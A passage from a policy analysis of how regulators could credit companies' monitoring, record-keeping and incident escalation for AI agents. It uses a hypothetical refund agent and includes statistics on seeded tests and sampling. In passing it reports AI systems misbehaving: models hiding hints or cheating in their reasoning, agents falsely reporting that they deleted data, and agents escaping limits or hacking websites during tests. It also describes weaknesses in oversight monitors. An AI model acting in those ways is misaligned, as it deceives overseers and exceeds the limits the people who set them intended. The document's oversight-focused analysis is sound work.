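| Less sensitive monitor, which catches 70% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of lawful actions | 350 of 500 | 1,350 | 26% | 112 |
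| Original monitor plus a second check, which passes on 90% of real alerts and 5% of false ones | 405 of 500 | 905 | 45% | 75 |

The second check is attractive, but it discards 45 real violations, so the retailer should report the detection rate of the whole process, from the agent's action to a person's decision. If reviewers recognise 90% of the violations they read, the process catches 73% of all violations, or 67% with 92% coverage. A regulator who saw only the monitor's 90% detection rate would think the program was much more effective than it is.

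Some companies let agents act without human review if the action passes automated checks. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports on companies whose agents change software or systems in live use. In August, 56% allowed some changes on automated checks alone or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. A fall that large in one month may partly reflect who answered the survey. The retailer could more easily defend relying on automated checks for small refunds, which cost the customer nothing, than for refusals.

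### How long a violation goes unnoticed

In the example, about 16 violations occur each day, so a month's delay in recognising them could affect about 500 customers. The retailer should measure this delay from the agent's action to the moment a person recognises the violation. Escalation covers what that person must do next.

SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews each interaction within 30 minutes after it ends. In five months, it covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's tests. No session outside testing triggered an alert at the highest severity level.

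That number of alerts is manageable, but it could mean either that the agents rarely misbehaved or that the monitor missed much of their misbehaviour. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that METR, an evaluation organisation, later stress-tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

Average detection times also make a company's monitoring look faster than it is, because they leave out violations that nobody has found. Anthropic's January incident would not have counted in its average until August, when it would have been included as a delay of about seven months. The retailer should report its longest delay as well as its average, and test how quickly its staff notice violations whose timing it already knows.

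### Seeded tests

A company cannot calculate its detection rate from its alerts alone, because it doesn't know how many violations it missed. The 450 real alerts in the example could be 90% of 500 violations or 9% of 5,000. Many companies seem to rely on impressions. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering staff by the software company Splunk, in which 58% said they could reliably catch an AI model inventing an answer, but 56% had no way to measure the quality of their agents' output. If everyone answered both questions, at least 14% said they could reliably catch invented answers but had no way to measure output quality.

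Seeded tests measure the share of violations that the retailer's monitoring catches. The retailer or an auditor plants known violations, or realistic imitations of them, and counts how many the monitoring detects. For example, to avoid misleading real customers, the tester could insert invented conversations in which the agent says the retailer does not accept returns of faulty goods.

Suppose the retailer plants 59 violations and catches them all. If its true detection rate were 95%, the chance of this would be 0.95 to the 59th power, or about 4.8%. At any lower rate, the chance would be smaller. The result therefore supports, at 95% confidence, a detection rate of at least 95%. At the same confidence level, the retailer would need 29 tests without a miss to support a rate of at least 90%, and 299 to support a rate of at least 99%.

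With 93 tests and one miss, the retailer could still support a detection rate of at least 95%. But it must fix the number of tests in advance and report every round, because a company that kept repeating the tests and reported only its best round could make a mediocre monitor look good.

The tests must also be independent, meaning that catching one violation does not make catching the next more likely. Fifty-nine rewordings of the same false statement are close to a single test. The tests must represent the violations the agent might really commit, including subtle ones. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments would easily pass the 95% standard, but only for cheating on programming tests. The retailer would learn almost nothing from that result about how well the reviewer catches false statements to customers.

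The biggest weakness of seeded tests is that they cover only the kinds of violation somebody thought of. If all 59 tests concern returns, they provide no evidence that the monitor would notice the agent sending one customer's address to another. The retailer could run 59 tests for each of five kinds of violation, 295 in all, and still not know whether the monitor would catch a sixth. Ordinary seeded tests also don't show how well a monitor would detect violations by an agent that was trying to hide them.

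The planted cases should go through the whole process, including human review, and the reviewers should not know which cases are planted. Otherwise, the tests measure only the software, or how reviewers work when they know they are being tested. The retailer should repeat the tests after any substantial change to the agent or the monitor.

### Random samples and the rule of three

Seeded tests measure how often the company notices violations. To measure how often the agent breaks the law, the retailer has people carefully review a random sample of all the agent's actions, whether or not the monitor flagged them.

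If they find no violations, the retailer can use the "rule of three". If the true violation rate is p, the chance of finding none in n actions is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After finding no violations in a sample of 3,000 actions, the retailer can therefore be 95% confident that the violation rate is no higher than about 0.1%.

A rate of 0.1% in a million actions is 1,000 violations, twice as many as in the example. A sample of 3,000 actions would have a 22% chance of containing none of the example's 500 violations. Reviewing the sample would take 250 hours at five minutes an action, and lowering the limit to 0.01% would take ten times as long.

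The retailer can do better by sampling where violations are likely. If the agent refuses 20,000 refunds a month and all 500 violations are among them, 2.5% of refusals are wrongful. A random sample of about 120 refusals, or ten hours' work, would then have a 95% chance of including at least one violation. But the result would apply only to refusals, so the retailer would need a separate, smaller sample of everything else.

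The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they read. If they recognise only half, the limit from 3,000 clean actions doubles to 0.2%. Reviewers who wrongly believe that customers can never return sale items will pass the agent's false statements to that effect, however many they read. The limit also covers only the period sampled and counts all violations equally, whether a disastrous disclosure or a wrongly refused £10 refund.

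Unlike seeded tests, random samples can turn up a kind of violation nobody expected. For example, a reviewer looking for false statements about returns may notice that the agent has been sending people the wrong addresses. A good program would therefore use both and add each new kind of violation it finds to its seeded tests.

### METR's review of Anthropic

The most relevant outside assessment of a company's monitoring concerns a developer's use of its own agents. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning its models pursuing aims it had not intended. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors its internal use of Claude and tests that monitoring.

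METR examined this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

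The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, although METR says Anthropic redacted nothing and no conclusions changed.

A regulator considering credit for the retailer should be just as careful with a clean record. A year without a serious violation might show that the monitoring works, but it might also mean that the agent had few chances to do harm, or that the customers it misled gave up. The regulator should also read some of the alerts and the mistakes the company missed, because a summary can leave out the examples that would change its mind. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists one disclosure of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. A high average detection rate would have offered little reassurance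 about those agents, because they were not being monitored.

### What a small deployer could show

Small companies cannot do all this, and the US sentencing guidelines already require less formality from them. They will usually buy their monitor from a vendor, perhaps the one that supplied the agent. Reed and colleagues point out that knowledge of an AI system's risks often stays with companies further up the supply chain, sometimes because it is commercially confidential. They would keep the firm using the system primarily responsible, but would also consider what each company knew and could control.

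The vendor can more easily run hundreds of seeded tests because it can spread the cost over all its customers. The shop could reasonably rely on those results if the vendor told it which version it had tested, which kinds of violation it had included, and how many the monitor had missed. But the vendor's tests probably won't cover the shop's own returns policy. The shop could spend a day planting 20 false statements about that policy and checking whether the monitor catches them. If it catches all 20, the result supports a detection rate of at least 86%.

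Suppose the shop's agent has 2,000 conversations a month and refuses 200 refunds. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of conversations, the owner has about 20 false alarms to read, which takes less than two hours. The owner could also read 59 randomly chosen refusals in about five hours. If 5% of the refusals were wrongful, the sample would have at least a 95% chance of including one.

A reasonable minimum for a small shop seems to be a list of the agents it uses, the vendor's test results, a few tests of its own and a monthly sample that somebody reads. Giving credit for the vendor's certificate alone would be unreasonable, since every customer of that vendor would have it, including those that ignored their alerts. Pogorelec reports that 38% of the staff Splunk surveyed said their organisation had not decided who was responsible for a misbehaving agent. A small shop can solve that problem more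 easily than a large company, by naming its owner as the person responsible.

The standard should also depend on what the agent can do. A five-person firm whose agent moves clients' savings could cause far more harm than a large retailer whose agent only answers questions about delivery times. The DRCF suggests setting clear thresholds at which an agent must seek human approval. A small firm could set a low threshold and have a person approve every large payment before the agent makes it. For the few actions that could ruin a customer, this would protect people better than a monitor the firm cannot afford to test.

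## What records would have to show

Seeded tests and random samples work only if the company kept a record of what its agent did. Robinson reports that the Justice Department, in a December 2026 memo, asked prosecutors to evaluate whether that record would "permit a reliable account" of the instructions, decisions, warnings and actions of the people involved, and of what the AI system did.

An agent's log usually records only what the system did. It might show that the refund agent refused a customer, but any warning from a supervisor to a manager about such refusals would be in an email or a chat message. The retailer needs to keep both the log and the messages, because a fraud charge would depend on what people knew.

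The memo singles out zero data retention. Under this arrangement, a model provider does not store prompts (the text a customer's software sends to the model) or outputs after processing them, with exceptions that vary by provider. Prosecutors should ask whether choosing this arrangement was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence.

That seems fair, since the arrangement protects customers' data and the company can still have records. If the retailer runs the agent on its own systems, its software sends every prompt and receives every output, so the retailer can save copies. If a vendor runs the agent and also keeps no records, the retailer may have only the messages its customers received.

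Prosecutors may also ask whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins, which default settings can make impossible. Robinson (2026) reports in *Microsoft spotlights agent identity preview in a week of government scrutiny* that Microsoft's identity service keeps sign-in and audit logs for seven days on its free tier and 30 days on paid ones. If a customer complained after six weeks, those logs would be gone unless the retailer had copied them elsewhere.

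### The record of one refusal

Suppose a customer in England buys a toaster in a sale on 2 June and finds that it does not heat. On 10 June she asks for a refund. She has 30 days to reject faulty goods, including sale items, but the AI agent tells her that sale items cannot be returned. The table shows what a usable record of this refusal would contain.

| Field | Entry for the toaster |
|---|---|
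| Agent and model version | Refund agent, copy 14, with the exact versions of the vendor's software and the underlying model |
| Instructions | The full instructions and returns policy in force at that moment, and who last changed them |
| Permissions | Could read orders, write to customers and pay refunds of up to £200 |
| Data read | The customer's message, her order and notes on two earlier cases |
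| Tool calls (requests to other software) | Looked up the order and sent a message, but made no request to the payment system |
| Result | The exact words sent to the customer, with no refund paid |
| Approvals | None required and none given |
| Time | 10 June, from 14:02:07 to 14:02:31 |

Now suppose the retailer kept everything except the instructions. It saved a link to the instructions file, but overwrote the file on 20 June. An investigator could establish that the agent had information that the toaster was faulty and that it misstated the customer's rights, but not why it misstated them.

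The instructions may have been correct and the agent may have misapplied them, or a manager may have added a line on 8 June telling the agent to treat all sales as final. The CMA could fine the retailer in either case, but the manager's line could also support a fraud charge and disqualify the retailer from compliance credit. Without the old instruction file, the retailer could not prove the innocent explanation even if it was true. Saving every version of the instructions, with its date and author, would have cost almost nothing.

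If the records left out the data the agent read, nobody could tell whether it had copied its answer from another agent's note, as agents copied cheats in Vaid's experiments. The retailer would also need the model version to repeat the case and see whether the agent would make the same mistake.

The record must also distinguish the agent from the people who use it. New York's financial regulator warned on 3 December, in a request for information about consumer-facing agents, that this may not always be possible. Microsoft is testing a feature that gives some agents their own accounts, so that a company can tell an agent's access requests from its user's. But Robinson notes that the resulting logs show sign-ins and administrative operations, not everything the agent did. The FBI has also warned that attackers hijack accounts belonging to software, so an entry under the agent's name does not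 prove the agent was acting on the company's instructions.

Blycha and colleagues also point out that current technical protocols can establish that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted that authority. The retailer should therefore record who approved the agent's permissions and what entitled that person to do so.

### Detecting later changes

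A company under investigation has a reason to alter its logs. It can make alterations detectable with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a mathematical function calculates from data. Changing one letter of the data produces a completely different hash, and with a good function, finding other data with the same hash is impractical.

To link the entries in a log, the software calculates each hash from the new entry and the previous hash together:

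hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone later changes entry 500 from "refused" to "refunded", the entry no longer matches its hash. Recalculating that hash would break the link to entry 501, and repairing each link would break the next, up to the end of the log.

Someone who controls the whole log could still change an entry and recalculate every later hash. The retailer can guard against this by sending the latest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor, every evening. A rewritten log would not match the hashes the auditor holds, so anyone wanting to change an entry undetected would have to do it before the retailer sends the next hash.

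Hashes protect false entries as well as true ones. If an agent falsely reports deleting a customer's data, as some did in Shapira and colleagues' tests, and the log records this as fact, the hashes will prove only that nobody has changed the entry since.

They do not prove that the log is complete either. If the retailer stopped logging one copy of its agent for a week, the remaining entries would still link. Some tools miss part of an agent's activity by design. Microsoft's firewall for agents, for example, inspects their traffic with remote tool servers but cannot inspect traffic with servers that run on the same device. Comparing the log with payment records, as the retailer does to check its monitor's coverage, would expose many missing or false entries.

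### The reconstruction test

The simplest way to test whether records are good enough is to have someone outside the team that runs the agent pick 50 past actions at random and try to reconstruct each one from the records, without help from the team or the agent. The tester would have to establish what the agent did, which instructions and data it had, who had authorised it, and whether anyone had already been warned about that kind of behaviour. No regulator appears to require this test, but one of the memo's sample questions is whether independent staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across different systems and outside companies.

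The tester should draw the 50 actions from records other than the agent's log, because an action missing from the log could never be selected from it. Payment records would work for refunds. Refusals leave no payment, so the tester would need the email server or the list of closed cases to find them. Some of the actions should be almost old enough for the retailer to delete their records, since recent actions are usually the easiest to reconstruct.

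If the tester reconstructs all 50, the retailer can be 95% confident that its records are good enough to reconstruct at least 94% of its agent's actions. If the tester reconstructs 45, the best estimate is 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be between 78% and 97%. The pattern of failures may matter more than the score. Five failures from the same week in March suggest that logging broke down that week and that the retailer has lost far more than five records.

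### Whether written reasoning explains an action

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and New York's regulator has asked how firms document an agent's reasoning and keep it as evidence. Experiments suggest that this text is a useful but unreliable explanation of the agent's behavior.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) inserted hints about the answers into questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. METR found later that year that models nearly always revealed hints that were too complicated to use without working through them in writing. Deciding to refuse a refund for a toaster takes little reasoning, so the lower rates from the first study are probably more relevant.

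A model's reasoning can still help catch misconduct. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI monitor caught 95% of a set of cheats on programming tasks when it could read the model's reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

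Current models are much more capable than those in these experiments, so the percentages may have changed. It is sensible to treat incriminating reasoning as strong evidence and innocent reasoning as weak evidence. Some providers also give customers only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out the important part.

Repeating the case is often a better way to find the cause. The retailer could give the agent the toaster request 100 times with the manager's line in its instructions and 100 times without it. If the agent refused 90 times with the line and 3 times without it, the line probably caused the original refusal, even if the agent's reasoning never mentioned it. This test works only if the retailer has kept the instructions and data and can still use the same version of the model.

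### What the law requires companies to keep

The EU AI Act's specific logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or borrowers, so they would not cover the refund agent. The European Commission's *Article 12* sets out the first duty, which requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

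Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must record the times of each use, the database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the results. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what to record for other systems. A company might satisfy Article 12 and still fail the reconstruction test because it had not kept the agent's instructions.

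The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that EU financial law already requires. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* shows that providers, the companies that supply these systems, have the same six-month minimum.

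The EU has postponed these logging duties, among others, until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It did so mainly because the technical standards were not ready, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) confirms that the new dates cover deployers as well as providers.

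Companies need more than logs to prove that someone supervised the system. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* recommends evidence including the reviewer's name and authority, what triggers an intervention, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. It warns companies not to rely on an organisational chart as proof of supervision.

Six months is also too short for many investigations. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for longer, and a customer in England generally has six years to sue for breach of contract.

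US securities law is stricter. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep business communications for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. They must store electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or with an audit trail of every change and deletion.

*AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026) discusses how record-keeping rules apply to AI. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, treats an AI chatbot's exchanges with the public as communications. The treatment of internal uses is less clear. Output that forms part of a compliance process may be a record, while a draft that someone edits and saves elsewhere may not be. One lawyer in the paper says that some firms keep more than they think the rules require because they don't know how regulators will react.

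### Reasons to keep less

Keeping records for long periods can conflict with UK and EU data protection law, which allows a company to keep personal data only for as long as it needs the data for a legitimate purpose. An opinion article in Corporate Compliance Insights raises this objection to the Justice Department's expectations about business messages, and adds that large archives are expensive and attract criminals.

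The retailer can meet much of this objection by keeping some information longer than the rest. For example, it might keep whole conversations for a year, and then only the agent's version, instructions and decision, without the customer's name or address. If the log contains only a hash of each conversation, the retailer can delete the conversation without breaking the links between hashes. It should include a random value in each hash and delete that value too, so that nobody can use the hash to test guesses about what the customer wrote.

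Storing a text-based agent's records is cheap. A million actions a month at 20 kilobytes each come to 240 gigabytes a year, which would cost about $5 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte per month. Securing the archive, answering customers' requests for their data and searching the records at lawyers' request could cost far more.

Logs can also help customers sue, but a company that expects a lawsuit cannot simply delete them. US courts can penalise a party that fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence, and can tell a jury to assume that deliberately destroyed evidence was unfavourable. In May 2025, a judge hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered it to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers with zero data retention, because it had never stored their data. In many cases, a company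 can therefore lawfully avoid creating evidence if it decides to early enough. This makes it more important to ask, as the memo does, whether that choice was reasonable.

Legal privilege can cover a lawyer's advice about the refund agent, and sometimes a log analysis that lawyers commission for a lawsuit. It does not normally cover the logs themselves, which the retailer creates in the ordinary course of business. The retailer could ask its lawyers to run the reconstruction test and try to keep the results confidential, but it could hardly rely on those results for compliance credit while withholding them from prosecutors.

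## What escalation and self-reporting would have to show

A retailer could record every false statement its refund agent makes and still let the agent go on making them. Escalation means that a warning reaches someone with the authority and duty to act on it. A company that wants compliance credit should be able to show that its escalation works from the first alert until it has repaired the harm. Sometimes the company must also report itself to the authorities, which is harder to encourage because reporting may lead to punishment.

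### From alert to repair

The table follows a warning about the refund agent through six steps.

| Step | What the retailer should settle in advance | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the alert | Who is on duty, and who takes over if that person doesn't answer | Response times in unannounced drills, including at night |
| Decide | How soon someone must halt the agent or explain in writing why not | Share of alerts decided on time, and a second look at those closed without action |
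| Stop the agent | What the person on duty may switch off without permission | Cases where staff halted an agent that was saving the retailer money |
| Tell people | Which managers, customers, vendors and regulators must hear, and when | Dated messages, compared with the time of the alert |
| Repair the harm | How to find and repay everyone affected | Share of affected customers who got their money |
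| Fix the cause | Who changes the agent, and who confirms that the change worked | The same test repeated after the change and some months later |

Suppose the agent refuses 20,000 refunds a month, or about 28 an hour. On a Friday evening a manager changes its instructions, and a quarter of its refusals become wrongful. If no one acts on the alert until Monday evening, about 500 customers will have received a false answer, compared with about 14 if someone on duty halts the agent within two hours.

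Staff may hesitate to halt an agent if customers would then get no answer. The retailer can make this easier by allowing a partial stop, in which the agent keeps paying refunds but passes every intended refusal to a person. This prevents the false refusals with little disruption to customers.

If a retailer's staff have never halted an agent, the agent may just be reliable. A regulator could test whether staff would halt it when necessary by planting a serious violation and timing the response. If staff have halted an agent, the regulator should ask what happened to them afterwards, since a poor appraisal for the person who stopped it would discourage others from doing the same.

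Alerts closed without action need a similar check. If reviewers dismiss 10,000 alerts a month and 100 of those are real violations, a random sample of 300 dismissed alerts has a 95% chance of including at least one violation. Rereading the sample would take about 25 hours at five minutes per alert.

### Why human review becomes routine approval

Escalation depends on people questioning an automated system's output, and they often don't. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow the system's advice too readily and to overlook problems it does not flag.

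In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some students also had an automated aid, which they knew was less reliable than the instruments. When the aid did not flag an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. When the aid gave wrong advice that the instruments contradicted, they followed it about 65% of the time.

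Experts are vulnerable to automation bias too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists did so 80% and 20% of the time, respectively.

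People also miss things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that volunteers searching images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading messages is a different task, but a reviewer who finds a real violation in only 4% of alerts probably becomes less attentive in a similar way. An automatic second check that raises the share of real alerts to 45% may therefore improve reviewers' judgement as well as save them time.

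Time pressure can reduce review to a formality. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims that a system had flagged over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of the process, but a regulator should still ask a retailer how long its reviewers spend on each alert.

Telling reviewers to be careful is unlikely to solve the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Accountability seems to help more. In a second flight experiment, Skitka and her colleagues found that students made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

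The retailer could apply this by measuring its reviewers on the violations they recognise rather than the alerts they close. It could also hide the monitor's explanation until the reviewer has recorded an opinion, which takes longer but gives the company a second, independent judgement. It could then plant violations to test whether either change had worked.

### Two months to notice, 35 seconds to stop

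In July 2026, an Anthropic model under test submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of about two months. The tip did little harm because the police had marked it as spam, not because of Anthropic's precautions.

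Most of the delay came before anybody at Anthropic knew about the tip. The same would be true of many violations by a deployer's agent, because the people it deals with often can't tell that anything is wrong. The police had no reason to suspect a test at an AI company, and a customer who believes a false statement about her rights has no reason to complain. A company therefore cannot rely on outsiders to start its escalation process.

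The retailer's task is harder in one respect, because its refund agent contacts real people all day and the retailer has to examine what the agent tells them. Anthropic could treat any contact with a real police force as an alarm, since a model under test should not normally make such contact.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI built its current controls after a research model gained limited internet access. That incident led the company to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The pause is more useful evidence for a regulator than the halt time, because it shows that OpenAI was willing to stop valuable work for eleven days.

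At 28 refusals an hour, the refund agent would usually not refuse anyone in 35 seconds. The retailer would therefore gain almost nothing from a faster switch, but it would gain a great deal from shortening the hours or weeks before someone uses it. The switch's speed matters more for an agent that makes thousands of payments a minute. Stopping a model's output does not cancel payments it has already requested, so a drill should run until the agent's last action has taken effect.

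A deployer that buys its agent from a vendor may have no control over the model. It can still cut off the agent's access to its payment and messaging systems, and it should practise doing so without the vendor's help.

### What the incident rules require

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) explains that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report that an AI agent has escaped its limits. State laws cover the largest developers. California gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the beginning of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. All three states define these incidents so narrowly that no escape has yet clearly qualified.

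The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI reported to the EU's AI Office that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI Office found the report insufficient and opened an investigation, although Fischer and Presta doubt whether the law required OpenAI to report the hack.

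The UK Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop AI systems among the gaps in the country's rules.

These rules would not make the retailer report its refund agent's false statements, but it would have to report some other failures. If the agent sent customers' addresses to strangers, for example, UK data protection law would normally require the retailer to tell the ICO within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

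*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that reporting should cover the whole supply chain for AI agents, partly because developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often cannot see what happens to those models. This is a good argument for including deployers, who may have the only record of an incident.

The most detailed official description of a good response comes from three US agencies: NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. On 16 October 2026 they published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents. As Hoefer describes them, companies should:

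- preserve the evidence and keep tamper-resistant logs;
- reconstruct what the agents did;
- find the root cause and write a report on the response;
- strengthen the controls before the system resumes operation.

The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Actions that an attacker directs, for instance by hiding instructions in a message, do not count as the agent's own. The agencies also want to hear about near misses, meaning events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

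The agencies wrote these practices for developers, but a deployer could adopt nearly all of them if it changed the definition of an incident. The refund agent finding a way around its £200 payment limit would resemble a control incident. It would do more harm if it misread the returns policy and misled 500 customers, but that might not breach any control. A deployer's definition should therefore include probable breaches of law as well as escapes from its controls.

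The last practice is particularly useful as a condition for credit. A retailer that halts its agent on Friday and restarts it unchanged on Monday has only postponed the problem. The retailer should have to show that it let the agent refuse refunds again only after the agent passed the test it had failed.

### From a demand to an offer

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump created in September 2026 to shape AI policy, began by demanding that AI developers immediately disclose incidents and repair any harm. It was responding to Anthropic's disclosure in October that a model the company was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late reports, poor fixes or companies that avoided responsibility, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day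 clock* (Stan, 2026). At its first formal meeting on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of building a reporting system. It did not discuss any new laws or rules.

On 12 November, Trump's AI task force discussed ways to encourage companies in critical sectors such as banking and energy to report vulnerabilities and attacks "without fear of legal consequences". Michael separately described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. The most reliable account of the meeting is a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), which relies on a statement from an administration spokesperson. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) points out that the ideas discussed were possible approaches and gave nobody new legal protection.

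An unnamed official went further, according to a Chinese-language report, 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026). The official said the task force had urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months so that AI companies would report serious security incidents. The old standards for taking action, the official said, might discourage companies from sharing information. The two accounts are compatible, but only the official said the task force recommended leniency for AI companies themselves.

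Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, reports that a presidential memo dated 7 December directs agencies to spend the next year encouraging voluntary reports of cyber incidents, including those that companies have no duty to disclose. Agencies are to review their rules and propose ways to reduce companies' potential liability from reporting. Companies remain responsible for fixing the weaknesses they report.

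The memo does not yet promise any particular company leniency. It also concerns cyber threats, so it would be relevant if someone hijacked the refund agent, but probably not if the agent misled customers on its own. A 2015 law, the main existing protection for companies that share cyber threat information, was due to expire on 11 December. *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries had asked Congress to extend it through 2035.

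### Whether leniency would buy late and trivial reports

The case for leniency is that a candid report gives prosecutors and customers' lawyers the evidence they need against the company. Hoefer notes that it may show what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. A company may then save money by staying silent, as Arlen's calculation for the sentencing credit showed. If the retailer faced a $10 million penalty and a 15% chance of discovery, its expected penalty for staying silent would be $1.5 million, so even an 80% reduction, to $2 million, would be too small to make reporting worthwhile.

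A regulator could raise the reduction above 85%. It could instead set a penalty of more than about $13.3 million for violations that a company knew about and hid, so that staying silent would cost the company more than $2 million on average. The second option is better where the law allows it, because it does not make the violation itself cheaper.

Critics of leniency can point out that companies choose what to report and when. Under the EPA's Audit Policy, companies tended to disclose violations that were less serious than those inspectors found. A retailer with 500 false refusals might report ten, receive protection and leave the rest undisclosed. Or it might wait until a journalist called before reporting them all.

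Recent delays also suggest that fear of penalties is only part of the problem. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics website, and then emailed a public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after a newspaper asked. Yet companies mostly bear no legal responsibility for such incidents. OpenAI later admitted that it should have shared its early findings before finishing its investigation. A rule requiring a short first report and a full one later might have prevented that delay, but leniency would not have.

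Aviation offers a more encouraging example. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others in US aviation. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension, even if the aviation regulator learns of it another way. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and pilots lose it if the regulator has found another violation in the previous five years. Unlike pilots, who rarely profit from a mistake, the retailer keeps money every time its agent wrongly refuses a refund, so a safe harbour for companies should always require repayment.

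GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends piloting safe harbours for early, candid reports, together with mandatory reporting of near misses and independent investigation of serious incidents. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, puts more emphasis on mandatory reporting, arguing that voluntary reports have proved insufficient. The two approaches work well together. A company that must report serious incidents can still earn a lower penalty for reporting quickly and fully, and leniency for near misses has little downside for the public because there is usually no harm to punish.

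Two conditions would answer much of the objection about late and trivial reports. The deadline should run from the first alert that a competent reviewer would have recognised, so that a company cannot gain time by leaving alerts unread. Protection should cover only the violations the company describes, plus any it could not reasonably have found by searching its records. If the retailer reported ten false refusals when a simple search would have found 500, it would get no protection for the other 490.

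## Who checks the program, and on what terms credit could be given

The retailer can run its own tests, keep its own logs and time its own drills, but it gains if the results look good, so someone else has to judge them before a penalty reduction depends on them.

### Four possible judges

| Judge | What it can see | Who pays it | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor, after a violation | Nearly everything, including emails and logs | Taxpayers | Judges late, and only companies whose programs missed something |
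| Regulator, before any violation | Whatever the law lets it inspect | Taxpayers, or fees from the companies it regulates | Has too few staff, so it checks documents instead of results |
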